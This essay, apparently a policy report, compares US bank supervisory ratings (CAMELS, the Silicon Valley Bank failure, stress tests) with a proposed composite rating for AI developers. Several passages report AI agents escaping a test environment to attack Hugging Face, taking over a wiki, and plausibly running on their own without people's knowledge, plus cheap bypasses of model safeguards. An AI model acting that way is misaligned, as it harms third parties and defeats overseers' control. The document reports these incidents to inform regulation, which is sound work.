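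Voluntary disclosure has similar limits. The Standard's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* (2026) notes that OpenAI acknowledged some incidents only after others had reported them. OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki in the spring, and according to Reuters, company officials knew and chose not to disclose it. OpenAI replied that the takeover was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. In September it published six reports on other misbehaviour and promised more, but said the six were not a complete account.

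METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR also wants investigators to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. Wijk and colleagues could do neither with the main model in the attack. They could describe what the agents did, but not establish how training had led to it or whether the model would do something worse in other circumstances.

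The European Commission's AI Office would be in a stronger position than an outside reviewer, because a developer cannot choose its regulator or veto the regulator's findings. The office could also set the questions and the dates. But its powers would be of little use in a case like this one if the law did not cover a research model that the developer never planned to sell.

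## How bank supervisors' composite ratings work and how well they have done

The outside reviewers of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked different questions and reported in different terms, so nobody can rank the companies from the reviews. American bank supervisors have had a common scale since 1979. It now covers more than 8,500 banks, savings associations and credit unions, according to Morgan Lewis' *Banking Agencies Propose Major Changes to How Financial Institutions Are Rated* (2026). Examiners grade each institution from 1 (best) to 5 on six components, whose initials spell CAMELS, and then give it one composite grade on the same scale.

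### From six grades to one

The table follows the wording that the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council (FFIEC), a joint body of federal and state supervisors, proposed in the Federal Register (2026).

| Component | Question | Some of the things examiners look at |
|---|---|---|
| Capital adequacy | Could the bank absorb unexpected losses? | Amount and quality of capital, trend in problem loans, payouts to shareholders |
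| Asset quality | Will borrowers repay? | Lending standards, overdue loans, reserves for losses, heavy lending to one kind of borrower |
| Management | Do directors and managers control the bank's risks? | Board oversight, internal controls, audits, compliance with the law, conflicts of interest |
| Earnings | Can profits support the bank and add to its capital? | Level, trend and sources of profit, accuracy of forecasts |
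| Liquidity | Can the bank pay what it owes on time? | Assets it can sell quickly, variety and stability of its funding, emergency plans |
| Sensitivity to market risk | How badly could a change in interest rates or prices hurt the bank? | Effect of rate changes on earnings and capital, match between assets and debts |

The grades combine measurement with judgement. A bank whose capital exceeds the legal minimum can still get a 3 for capital if the examiner thinks it needs more capital for the risks it takes. A 5 for liquidity means the bank needs outside money immediately.

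A composite rating of 1 or 2 means the bank is basically sound. A 3 means supervisors have some concern but think failure unlikely. A 4 means failure is a distinct possibility, and a 5 means it is highly probable.

Supervisors do not average the component ratings to get the composite, because one severe weakness can destroy a bank that is strong in every other way. A bank that scored 1 on five components and 5 on liquidity would average about 1.7, even though it could not pay its depositors without help. Under the proposed definitions, a bank with a composite of 3 should generally have no component worse than 4, so this bank would normally get a 4 or a 5.

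Examiners may give some components more weight than others. Since 1996 their instructions have been to give "special consideration" to management, on the grounds that a bank's future depends heavily on how its managers respond to change.

### Secrecy and penalties

Examiners tell the bank's directors and senior managers the grades but do not publish them. A bad grade could frighten depositors into withdrawing their money and so cause the bank to fail. But secrecy also means that banks generally cannot challenge a grade in public, as Consumer Finance Monitor's *CAMELS Reform Arrives* (2026) points out, and that outsiders cannot see when supervisors are too slow to lower one. Some commenters on the 2026 proposal wanted supervisors to publish composite grades after 90 or 180 days.

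To count as "well managed", a bank needs a rating of 2 or better for both management and the composite. Debevoise's *What the FFIEC's Proposed Revisions to CAMELS Exam Ratings Mean* (2026) explains that without this status, the bank's parent company cannot fully use its powers to enter other financial businesses and buy financial companies. A bank with a poor rating also pays more for deposit insurance, finds it harder to get approval for acquisitions and loses access to faster application procedures. Supervisors may demand a private agreement to fix the problems, or impose a public order or a fine.

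A poor rating can also lead to more frequent examinations, because only well-managed, well-capitalised banks with assets below $6 billion qualify for the longer 18-month interval between full examinations, according to STL.News' *Fed Eases Examination Rules for Community Banks* (2026).

The penalties give banks a reason to care about the grade. They probably also make examiners want more evidence before lowering it, since the bank will dispute a downgrade that could block a merger.

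### Whether the ratings predict trouble

In the Federal Register notice, the FFIEC concludes from the academic literature that the ratings contain information that balance sheets and other public sources do not. It cites Correia and colleagues (2025), whose research suggests that the ratings have been more informative about bank failure than balance sheet figures alone. The FFIEC lists as a possible drawback of its own proposal that changing the ratings might make them less informative. Because the FFIEC wanted to justify the change, it had little reason to exaggerate how well the old system worked.

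But a rating can add information and still come too late. A composite 5 means that failure is highly probable, so a bank about to collapse should get one almost automatically. A downgrade from 2 to 3 while the bank still has time to recover is more useful to supervisors.

A grade's accuracy is harder to judge because the grade affects how the bank behaves. If a bank rated 4 cuts its risks in response and survives, the grade may look like a false alarm even though it helped prevent a failure. The FFIEC also cites Kupiec and colleagues (2017), who found that lending grew much more slowly at downgraded banks, after attempting to control for other factors.

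Grades can also become outdated, because an examination describes a bank at one time and the bank may change a lot before the next. Supervisors keep watching between examinations and may change a grade at any time, but they have to decide to do so, and at Silicon Valley Bank they took too long.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) served mainly technology and life sciences companies. Its parent group tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 as these customers deposited money. The bank put much of this money into long-term bonds. When interest rates rose in 2022, the bonds lost value and customers began to withdraw their deposits. On 8 March 2023, the group announced it had sold bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and the bank expected them to withdraw over $100 billion more on 10 March, the day California's regulator closed it.

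The Federal Reserve, the bank's main federal supervisor, then reviewed its own work. Its *Executive Summary* concludes that supervisors did not fully appreciate the dangers and were slow to act on those they found. The table lists three component grades and the composite rating alongside what examiners had noticed. The grades for capital, asset quality and earnings stayed at 2 throughout.

| Date of grade | Management | Liquidity | Sensitivity | Composite | What examiners had noticed |
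|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2019 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | Risk management needed "significant efforts" to meet supervisors' guidance. |
| April 2020 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | The bank's risk managers lacked authority, tools and resources. |
| May 2021 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | The bank managed interest rate risk poorly, but examiners issued no formal finding. |
| August 2022 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | Examiners had made six formal findings on liquidity and three on governance. |
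| Planned for early 2023 | – | – | 3 | – | The bank's simulations of interest rate risk were unreliable. |

The bank's grades were the same in 2017, 2018 and 2019. Supervisors downgraded it in August 2022, for the first time in more than five years, and it failed less than seven months later. The composite was 3 although the six components averaged about 2.2, because supervisors' judgement overrode the average.

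Examiners had criticised the bank long before they lowered its grades. According to the Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas*, the March 2019 letter also described weaknesses in how the bank managed liquidity and interest rate risk. These criticisms did not change the grades. The bank had exceeded its own limits on long-term interest rate risk on and off since 2017, but supervisors did not see that risk as material until late 2022.

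Part of the problem was that supervisors used the wrong measures. They often relied on the share of a bank's assets funded by "core deposits", which exclude large fixed-term deposits and brokered ones. SVB's funding looked stable by that measure, but its customers held large uninsured deposits and belonged to a close network, so they had good reason to leave quickly and could all leave together.

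How closely supervisors examined a bank depended mainly on its size. While SVB had less than $100 billion in assets, they did only limited reviews of its liquidity, and they spent fewer hours on it between 2017 and 2019 even though it was growing fast. After SVB passed $100 billion in 2021, the supervisory team expanded from about eight people to a planned 20, and the new team needed time to understand the bank.

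The old grade then made it harder for supervisors to give a worse one. In late 2021 the new team found fundamental weaknesses in liquidity management and considered a failing grade for the parent group's governance, which is rated on a separate scale for large companies. The Federal Reserve reports that supervisors decided they lacked enough support for a failing grade, partly because their predecessors had rated the company satisfactory only months earlier. Staff also described pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to meet a higher standard of proof. In practice they sought agreement from the Federal Reserve's headquarters before changing a grade.

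Supervisors postponed the next grades until they had examined governance. The May 2021 grades were for 2020, so for more than 15 months the bank's latest official grades described its condition in a year when it was much smaller. Supervisors postponed grades again in November 2022. Examiners had finished that year's examination, but the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's *2022 CAMELS Exam* (2022), a letter to the bank's chief executive, said that the grades would follow in early 2023, together with the parent group's. Issuing them together was meant to reduce duplication.

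At a meeting in January 2023, less than two months before the run, staff expected to lower the grade for sensitivity to market risk. They thought liquidity could go up or down, depending on future withdrawals, according to the Federal Reserve's *Additional Topics*.

In the review, the Federal Reserve examines its own failure and blames some of the delay on policy changes that others defend. The basic timing is well established, because ABA Banking Journal reports that the Federal Reserve's inspector general, its internal watchdog, also found that supervisors had identified weaknesses but did not lower the composite rating until August 2022.

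An earlier downgrade might not have saved SVB. The bank grew mainly by taking deposits, which a rating of 3 does not directly limit. Soon after the August downgrade, supervisors planned an agreement that would have required the bank to fix its problems, but they were still drafting it when the bank failed.

### The argument over management

The Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, considers the management grade the least objective part of CAMELS. It says a bank with strong finances can get a poor grade for disobeying examiners. It also objects that the other five components already take management into account, so one fault can count several times. Jonathan Gould, head of the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, shares the concern about double counting. The institute wants to abolish the component or replace it with one limited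 to operational risks and internal controls that could harm a bank's finances.

Supervisors' own analysis of ratings from 2000 to 2025 suggests that management has influenced the composite more than any other component, particularly in recent years. This supports the claim that management carries extra weight, but examiners were instructed to give it that weight. The analysis would count against the management component only if its grades were also worse at identifying banks in danger.

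The case for rating management is that bad management often comes before bad results. A bank can earn good profits for years while taking a risk it does not understand, and its capital will look adequate until the losses arrive. SVB fits this pattern. In August 2022, management was the only component that examiners graded 3, so a composite based only on the other five would have been satisfactory.

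Critics draw a different lesson from SVB. In testimony to the House Oversight Committee (2023), a witness compared the way supervisors examined the bank to management consulting and wanted them to concentrate on the core financial risks that led to its failure. The Federal Reserve's list of findings gives this criticism some support. Of the 31 open when the bank failed, 13 concerned computer systems, cyber security or data, six liquidity, and only one interest rate risk.

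The two lessons are compatible. Examiners were right that SVB was badly managed, but they were slow to connect this to the bonds and deposits that caused it to fail. Removing the management grade would not have made them look harder at the bonds, but requiring them to explain which losses the bad management could cause might have.

### The 2026 revision

In May 2026 the FFIEC proposed the first major revision of CAMELS in 30 years. Examiners would no longer give management special consideration. They would generally grade management 3 or worse only if weak risk management resulted in "material financial risk", although unreliable reporting, failure to safeguard assets or serious lawbreaking could also justify such a grade. Weak risk management alone could not justify a composite of 4 unless it had produced such a risk or visibly damaged the bank's finances. Examiners would also stop grading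 managers on their succession plans and how they respond to auditors and supervisors.

Some of these changes would make grades more predictable, such as requiring examiners to explain in writing why they considered any factor outside the published list. But dropping responsiveness is hard to reconcile with what happened at SVB, where, according to the Federal Reserve, the board often treated supervisors' findings as a compliance exercise.

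The CAMELS rule also leaves its central term, "material financial risk", undefined. Banks, credit unions and supervisors all expected the ambiguity to cause problems, according to Campbell's *Undefined 'material financial risk' in CAMELS rule draws fire* (2026). The OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation faced the same difficulty in August, when they issued a rule on when examiners may formally criticise a bank. According to National Law Review's *OCC and FDIC Finalize Rules to Refocus Bank Supervision* (2026), they declined to set a numerical threshold for "material" and required examiners to support their judgement with objective facts.

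One commenter objected that financial damage is a lagging indicator, and that relying on it could replace examiners' judgement about the future. The Federal Reserve inspector general's report on SVB's failure, *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023), had recommended guidance requiring supervisors of large banks to assess both forward-looking risks and financial indicators.

The FFIEC also asked whether a poor management grade should be rare when every other component is satisfactory. SVB had this combination of grades in August 2022, so such a rule would have made it even harder to issue a downgrade that already came too late.

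On 4 December 2026 the council announced a final version, which keeps the basic structure of CAMELS. FFIEC (2026) recommends that its member agencies adopt it, so the change takes effect at each agency only when that agency adopts it. The OCC has not yet done so. It expects to issue its own proposal shortly, and its examiners will use the existing system until it adopts changes, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Comptroller Gould Backs FFIEC Revisions to CAMELS Rating System* (2026).

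### A checklist for adapting the rating

A regulator adapting CAMELS to another industry would want to keep the features that made it useful:

- Examiners use confidential information that outsiders lack.
- Every firm gets grades for the same components on the same scale.
- One severe weakness can pull down the composite, however good the other grades are.
- A poor grade has consequences that the firm knows in advance.

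It would also need to avoid the features that let SVB's grades lag behind its condition:

- Examiners could criticise the same weakness year after year without lowering the grade.
- Lowering a grade took more evidence than leaving it alone.
- Grades followed an administrative calendar while the bank changed much faster.
- The depth of examination depended on the bank's size more than on its particular risks.
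- Standard measures missed what was unusual about the bank.
- After the downgrade, nobody had to fix the problems by a fixed date.

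## A composite rating for an AI developer

The argument for grading AI developers the way American supervisors grade banks has three premises. The first is that a developer's safety depends on several factors that examiners can assess separately. The second is that examiners can grade each factor consistently, so that a 3 means the same at every company. The third is that regulators can use one overall grade to act in proportion to the danger. If all three premises hold, a regulator should rate developers.

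No regulator has yet given an AI developer a composite rating, but nonprofit organisations have been grading developers from the outside since 2024. Their results are the best evidence so far on whether anyone can grade these companies consistently.

### The ratings that already exist

The broadest rating is the *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The institute's staff gathered evidence on 37 indicators from company documents, news reports, test results and a survey that five of the nine companies answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, governance, information sharing and "existential safety", which covers plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. The experts used a scale from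 A+ (4.3 points) to F (0) and could weight the indicators as they liked. The institute averaged their grades within each domain and then averaged the domain scores.

SaferAI, a French nonprofit, assesses less but in more detail. In its July 2025 ratings, described in Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025), it scored safety frameworks from 0% to 100% on each of 65 criteria. The later SaferAI assessment of 12 frameworks, by Stelling and colleagues, gives a quotation and a reason for each score. A framework that barely mentions a practice gets 10% for it. Saying that the company "may consider" a practice earns less than promising to do it. Overall scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%.

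The table lists the nine companies in the 2026 index, with their scores from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025).

| Company | Overall score, July 2025 | Overall score, July 2026 | Grade for safety framework, July 2026 | Framework score from Stelling and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.66 | B- | 34% |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.28 | C+ | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.01 | C | 20% |
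| Meta | 1.06 | 1.32 | C- | 21% |
| Z.ai | 0.62 | 0.88 | D- | – |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | 0.87 | D- | – |
| xAI | 1.23 | 0.65 | D | 16% |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 0.47 | F | – |
| Mistral | – | 0.33 | F | – |

The two raters ranked the frameworks of the five companies they both scored in almost the same order, disagreeing only about Google DeepMind and Meta. Stelling and colleagues explain that Meta commits more explicitly to modelling risks and to monitoring models after release, while Google DeepMind uses more phrases that let it decide later. AI Lab Watch, a tracker that scored a wider range of practices, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

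This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the Future of Life Institute took its criteria for frameworks from SaferAI and drew on evidence that SaferAI had collected. The raters also disagree about how good the frameworks are. One gave Anthropic's framework a B-, which most readers would take to mean a decent document, while the other gave it only 34%. Anthropic replaced its framework between the two assessments, but that probably doesn't explain the gap, since the index's reviewers criticised the new version for weakening the company's promise to pause. The raters have different ideas of what a good grade means. Bank examiners avoid much of this problem by using shared definitions of each grade.

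Readers cannot tell how far the seven experts agreed, because the institute keeps their individual grades confidential. The index also grades OpenAI's score of 2.28 inconsistently, as a C in its table and a C+ in its text. The discrepancy hardly matters in a ranking, but it would determine whether OpenAI faced a penalty if penalties applied to grades of C and below.

### What outside raters cannot see

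Both ratings rely mainly on what companies choose to write down. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it cannot verify the companies' claims and that it left out how well companies protect their models from theft, because they rarely disclose this. Stelling and colleagues checked whether a framework describes a process but did not assess whether the process works.

Testing the models can give different results from the index. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, ran the same attacks on the safeguards of four leading models and estimated what it would cost an attacker to get past them reliably. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the cost varied more than a hundredfold. The models from Anthropic and OpenAI withstood every attack, while the safeguards on those from Google and xAI could be bypassed cheaply. Yet Google DeepMind had received the same C+ for risk assessment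 in the index as Anthropic and OpenAI, and an overall score three times xAI's. The results are compatible, because the index rates a company's practices and the tests measure a single model's defences, but a regulator who had only the index would have had little reason to suspect Google's safeguards.

The index also put OpenAI first for risk assessment in the same month that OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face. The index covered evidence only up to 3 June, and the early warnings were inside the company. The reviewers did notice a related weakness: OpenAI had let outside testers finish their work on a model only after the company's staff had been using it widely for some time.

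An outsider with better access can ask several companies the same question. For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with non-public information about how the companies used them. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the study concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start running on their own without people's knowledge, at least on a small scale. A regulator with legal powers could collect the same kind of information from every developer and turn it into grades.

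A grade based on practices also stays the same if a company's models become more dangerous while its practices don't change. Anthropic's overall score rose by only 0.02 in a year in which, by the institute's account, its models learned to find and exploit thousands of unknown software flaws. Silicon Valley Bank similarly kept its grades while it tripled in size. A regulator's rating therefore needs a component for how dangerous the company's models are.

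### An illustrative rating

The rating below is invented to show how the parts could fit together. Each component gets a grade from 1 (best) to 5, as in CAMELS.

| Component | Question | What might earn a 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Danger of current capabilities | How much harm could the company's models do without any protection? | An unskilled person could use one to cause a catastrophe. |
| Strength of safeguards | How hard is it to get past the filters, monitoring and access limits? | Examiners get past them quickly and cheaply. |
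| Quality of evidence | Do the company's tests support its claims? | Many claims fail when examiners repeat the tests. |
| Security | Could somebody steal a model, or could one escape? | A team working for the examiners copies a model unnoticed. |
| Management | Can people who see a problem stop a release? | Leaders repeatedly release models over unanswered objections. |
| Readiness for incidents | How quickly would the company notice and contain a failure? | Outsiders keep discovering its breaches first. |

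Separate grades keep information that a single judgement would lose. In the July index, for example, Anthropic got a B+ for information sharing and a D+ for existential safety. But the components overlap. In the Hugging Face incident, weak barriers around a test, warnings that never reached the right managers and slow detection all contributed to the same attack. An examiner could mark a company down three times for one fault. American banks complain about this kind of double counting in the management grade. Assigning each finding to the one component where the company has to fix it would reduce the double counting.

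Unlike the other five components, danger measures what the company has to contain. A company can't get a 1 for it and stay at the frontier. Danger also determines how much some of the other grades matter. If a company's models are harmless, for example, poor security mostly hurts the company itself.

### Why the average misleads

Suppose a developer gets a 2 on five components and a 5, which is a worse rating, on the sixth. The average is (5 × 2 + 5) / 6 = 2.5, whichever component got the 5.

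A better rule would average the component grades, rounding halves towards the worse grade, and then cap the result so that the composite cannot be better than the worst critical component. A component is critical if failure there could lead to a catastrophe by itself or could hide one. Evidence is always critical. Safeguards and security become critical once the grade for danger is 3 or worse. The table applies this rule to Alder, the invented developer, and three invented competitors.

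| Developer | Danger | Safeguards | Evidence | Security | Management | Incidents | Average | Composite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 2 | 2 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.5 | 5 |
| Birch | 2 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 2.5 | 3 |
| Cedar | 4 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 2.8 | 5 |
| Elder | 5 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.5 | 3 |

Averaging would give all four companies a 3. Birch deserves it, because its models are easy to steal but a thief would gain little. Cedar's security is just as weak, but its models are much more dangerous, so a theft could be catastrophic. Yet its average is only a third of a grade worse than Birch's. Alder's 2 for danger comes from tests that the examiners found worthless, so nobody knows whether its models are as mild as Birch's or as dangerous as Elder's.

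Elder has the most dangerous models and protects them well. If danger could cap the composite, Elder and any company with equally capable models would get a 5 however good their safeguards were, so they would have no reason to improve them. But Elder's 3 is right only if examiners judge safeguards against the danger they have to contain, so that the same filter might earn a 2 on a weak model and a 4 on a strong one.

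Management does not trigger the cap in this sketch because it is the component on which examiners are most likely to disagree. Examiners who are worried about management should still be free to make the composite worse than the rule gives, with written reasons, but no examiner should be free to make it better.

A cap on every component would discard useful information. If the July index had capped each company's overall grade at that of its worst domain, Anthropic and OpenAI would have got a D+, Google DeepMind a D and the other six an F, all because of their grades in existential safety. Meta and Mistral would both have got an F, although Meta's average is four times Mistral's, and Meta could have improved in five domains without changing its grade. The Fs might be useful to a regulator that wants to know whether any company is ready to control much more powerful AI, but they would be a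 poor basis for penalties, because nobody has shown what an A would require.

The cap will also make examiners hesitate to give a 5, because one 5 decides the composite. Supervisors hesitated in the same way over Silicon Valley Bank. The regulator can limit this by tying the worst grades to clear-cut events, such as the team copying the model unnoticed.

Limiting the cap to dangerous models would also help with a complaint from Mistral, a French company that lets users download and modify its models. Mistral told AFP that the index's framework does not suit its approach, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Mistral has a point, since a company that gives its models away cannot monitor every user or prevent theft, and averaging would lower its rating even if the models were harmless. Under the illustrative rule, such a company could still get a reasonable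 composite while its models were weak. Once the danger grade reached 3, its lack of control would cap the composite. The cap would be justified because nobody can recall a model that people have downloaded.

### Grading the company and judging the model

A rating describes a company over a period, while a safety case concerns one system in one setting. How well a company is run does not determine whether a particular model is dangerous. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warns business customers that a good score does not certify how safely any particular model performs. A regulator should therefore never approve a model because its developer has a good grade, and should apply the same acceptable level of risk to every company.

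The regulator can still use the grade to decide how much proof to ask for. Suppose examiners record how often a company's claims hold up when they repeat the tests, and they want to be 95% confident in a new claim, which means odds of 19 to 1. New evidence multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, the same measure used for how strongly Alder's 40 failed attacks supported its claim.

| Share of the company's past claims that survived | Odds before the new evidence | Ratio needed to reach 19 to 1 |
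|---|---|---|
| 4 in 5 | 4 to 1 | about 5 |
| 1 in 2 | 1 to 1 | 19 |
| 1 in 5 | 1 to 4 | 76 |

For those attacks, the ratio was 1.25 with poor tools and 20 with a skilled team. The skilled team's result would be enough for a company in either of the first two rows, but a company in the last row would need further evidence of a different kind. The result with poor tools would not be enough for any company. The calculation assumes that old claims are a fair guide to new ones, which is doubtful when the new model is much more capable. Every case about a dangerous model should therefore include some outside testing, whatever the company's record.

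The composite could also set how often examiners visit and what the company may do in the meantime, as in this sketch:

| Composite | Safety cases | Examination |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | Examiners repeat a sample of the company's tests. | Full examination once a year |
| 3 | An outside team runs all the decisive tests. | Every six months, with dated repairs |
| 4 | The regulator must also approve each release and each wide internal use. | Continuous |
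| 5 | The company starts no new release or wide internal use until it has fixed the critical fault. | Continuous, with a deadline after which the regulator restricts existing models |

The regulator uses the composite to decide how closely to watch a company and the component grades to decide what the company has to repair. Cedar and Alder both have a composite of 5, but Cedar needs better security and Alder needs better tests. One reason to have a composite as well is that a company under pressure can always point to the components where it does well. A composite with fixed consequences makes it harder for the company to argue against action and for the regulator to postpone a decision.

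Reviews of safety cases should also inform the rating. If reviewers find that Alder's safety case relied on a badly designed test, the company's grade for evidence should fall, and the regulator should reopen any other cases that used the same test. The rating would also cover things that no safety case covers, such as the research model that OpenAI was testing when its agents attacked Hugging Face.

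### Calibrating a rating without failures

Researchers can check CAMELS grades against decades of bank failures, but no AI developer has had a catastrophe to check its grade against. Rather than wait for one, examiners can use smaller events, such as claims that fail when a test is repeated, thefts, escapes from test environments and the time a company takes to notice them. These are only a partial substitute, because a company might handle small incidents well and still be unprepared for a large one of a different kind, just as 30 years of flying did not show that the Nimrod was safe.

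Even with smaller events, there are too few companies for ordinary statistics. Suppose a regulator grades six developers, three well and three badly, and only the three with bad grades have serious incidents the next year. Random guessing would match this perfect result one time in 20. American bank supervisors can find much subtler patterns because they rate thousands of institutions.

The regulator can get more data by checking individual claims, since one safety case may contain dozens. It can also measure how consistent the grading is, without waiting for an incident, by having two teams grade each company independently. With six companies and six components, each round would give 36 pairs of grades to compare. The regulator should run this test before the ratings carry any consequences, and it should not attach penalties to them if the teams often differ by two grades.

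### Rewarding paperwork

A company can raise some grades just by writing better documents. Stelling and colleagues ranked G42 third and disclose that SaferAI had helped write the company's framework. That score does not show that G42 is safer than the nine companies below it, though its framework may well be good. Stelling and colleagues also cite xAI, which promised in its framework to share test results and then released Grok 4 without the usual report. Reviewers for the December edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) saw a persistent gap between companies' published frameworks and their practice.

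In the illustrative rating, examiners would have to attack the safeguards, repeat the tests, try to copy the model or stage an incident before giving a grade. They would treat a written policy only as a promise that they need to check. Companies will prepare for these exercises too, so examiners would have to vary them and keep some secret. This preparation can still improve security, for example when a company makes its model harder to steal because it expects someone to try.

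### Who pays the rater

Before the 2008 financial crisis, the banks that created mortgage securities chose and paid the credit rating agencies that graded them. An agency that was too strict could lose the next contract to a more lenient competitor. The agencies gave top grades to many securities that later lost much of their value. They had misjudged how many borrowers might default at once, but they also had little financial incentive to examine the risks more closely.

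AI developers already pay some of the people who test their models. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) describes how Google DeepMind paid outside evaluators for their time. The evaluators chose their own methods, but the company's staff judged how serious the results were and wrote the reports. The institute's 2026 reviewers were also concerned about payments by OpenAI. A developer that dislikes one evaluator's findings can hire another next time, although payment does not prove that a result is biased, and skilled testers have to earn a living.

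Lenient grading is most likely when the developer that pays for an evaluation can also choose the evaluator. A regulator could charge every developer a fee, assign the evaluators itself and rotate them, so that no evaluator would gain future work by being lenient. Thomas's proposed charge on companies that sell computing power would further separate the funding from the developers being graded.

Raters who take no money from the industry may have other interests. The Future of Life Institute says that the experts on its panel volunteered. But its indicators for information sharing include whether a company answered the institute's own survey and whether it endorsed a statement on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). The statement calls for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. A company could reject the statement and still be careful with its models.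 An advocacy group is entitled to reward companies that share its aims, but a regulator should grade companies only on what the law requires.

### Whether to publish the grades

The Future of Life Institute publishes its grades to put reputational pressure on companies. Stelling and colleagues cite research suggesting that companies often respond to public assessments, particularly when their reputation affects recruitment or their relations with regulators. Many AI researchers can choose where to work, so a developer with a bad grade might lose staff as well as customers.

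Bank supervisors keep their grades secret mainly because a bad grade could start a bank run. That reason is much weaker for AI developers. If customers leave a developer because of a bad grade, the company loses income, but its models do not become more dangerous. The customers may also move to a safer competitor. Publishing the grades would also let outsiders see when a regulator was too slow to lower one.

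The better argument for secrecy is that grades would help attackers. Thieves could use a published 5 for security to choose which company to rob, and criminals could use a 5 for safeguards to choose which model to try. FAR.AI still publishes a ranking of safeguards because it expects public comparison to push weak developers to catch up. But its tests used attacks that a determined criminal could probably find, whereas a regulator's grades would draw on confidential weaknesses that attackers might not know about.

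Publishing grades also gives a company more reason to fight a downgrade, particularly if it is about to sell shares. That could make examiners as slow to lower a grade as they were at Silicon Valley Bank. Keeping the new grade in force while the company appeals would limit the delay.

A reasonable compromise is for the regulator to publish every composite on a fixed date, along with the grades for danger, evidence, management and readiness. It would hold back the grades for safeguards and security until the company had fixed the fault or a deadline, perhaps 90 days, had passed. But if a company got a 5 overall and its published grades were all good, readers would know that the problem was in safeguards or security, though not which. The regulator might then have to delay the composite as well, and tell the public only that it had restricted the company's releases.

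## How bank stress tests work and where they have failed

A stress test estimates how a bank would fare in a specified adverse scenario, whereas a composite rating mostly describes the condition in which examiners found the bank. The Federal Reserve runs stress tests on the largest American banks every year and normally uses the results to set how much capital each must hold.

### From a scenario to a capital requirement

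The Federal Reserve designs a hypothetical severe recession. It collects detailed data on each bank's loans, securities and income, and uses its own models to estimate what the bank would earn and lose over the next nine quarters. From these estimates it projects the bank's capital ratio for every quarter, and it judges the bank on the lowest one. The main ratio uses common equity tier 1, a strictly defined form of capital that consists mostly of ordinary shares and retained profits.

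The table shows figures for an invented bank and for the 32 real banks in the 2026 test. The scenario comes from the Federal Reserve (2026), and the other real figures come from the Federal Reserve's *Results for Banks under the Severely Adverse Scenario*.

| Step | Invented bank | 2026 test |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario | A deep recession | Unemployment reaches 10%, house prices fall by about 30% and commercial property prices by 39%. |
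| Data | Capital of 10, risk-weighted assets of 100 | The banks' combined capital ratio is 12.8%. |
| Model | The bank loses 7 on loans and earns 3, a net loss of 4. | The banks lose $708 billion, and their revenue after running costs is $719 billion. |
| Lowest ratio | About 6% | 11.2% |
| Comparison with the minimum | 1.5 points above the minimum of 4.5% | All 32 banks stay above 4.5%. The lowest reaches 6.7%. |

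The estimate of income matters as much as the estimate of losses. Synchrony, a credit card lender, would lose 20.7% of its loans, the highest rate of any bank in the test. Its capital ratio would fall only from 12.6% to 12.5%, because its revenue would more than cover the losses. First Citizens would lose 8.6% of its loans but earn far less relative to its losses, and its ratio would fall from 11.2% to 6.7%.

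The 32 banks' combined ratio would recover to 12.7% by the end of the nine quarters, but supervisors look at the low point because a bank that would be healthy again in two years can still fail in the first year.

The Federal Reserve's capital plan rule turns the result into a requirement called the stress capital buffer:

buffer = starting ratio − lowest projected ratio + (four quarters of planned dividends ÷ risk-weighted assets)

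The buffer cannot be less than 2.5%. The rule adds dividends because the test assumes the bank pays none on its ordinary shares. If the invented bank plans dividends of 0.5 percentage points, its buffer is 10 − 6 + 0.5, or 4.5%. Added to the 4.5% minimum, this gives a requirement of 9%. A bank that started with exactly 9%, lost 4 percentage points and paid out 0.5 would end at the minimum. If the bank's ratio drops below 9% in normal times, the rule automatically limits its dividends, share buybacks and bonuses. The very largest banks must also hold a surcharge.

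For many banks, the 2.5-point floor on the capital buffer matters more than the stress scenario. In the 2026 test, the capital ratio fell by less than 2.5 points at 20 of the 32 banks, so only planned dividends could have lifted their buffers above the floor.

The combined fall of 1.6 points was also small by recent standards. S&P Global (2026) reports a fall of 2.8 points in 2024, the largest in seven years. A smaller fall can mean safer banks, an easier scenario or more generous models. The fall in 2025 was 1.8 points. The Federal Reserve's *Accessibility Tables* show that projected loan losses rose slightly from 2025 among the 22 banks used for the comparison. Higher projected interest income more than offset this increase.

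### Why the 2009 test restored confidence

In early 2009 investors could not tell which American banks would survive the fall in house prices. In February the Treasury secretary, Timothy Geithner, announced a stress test of the 19 largest. Regulators published the results in May, estimating that the banks could lose about $600 billion over two years, and told ten of them to raise a total of $75 billion.

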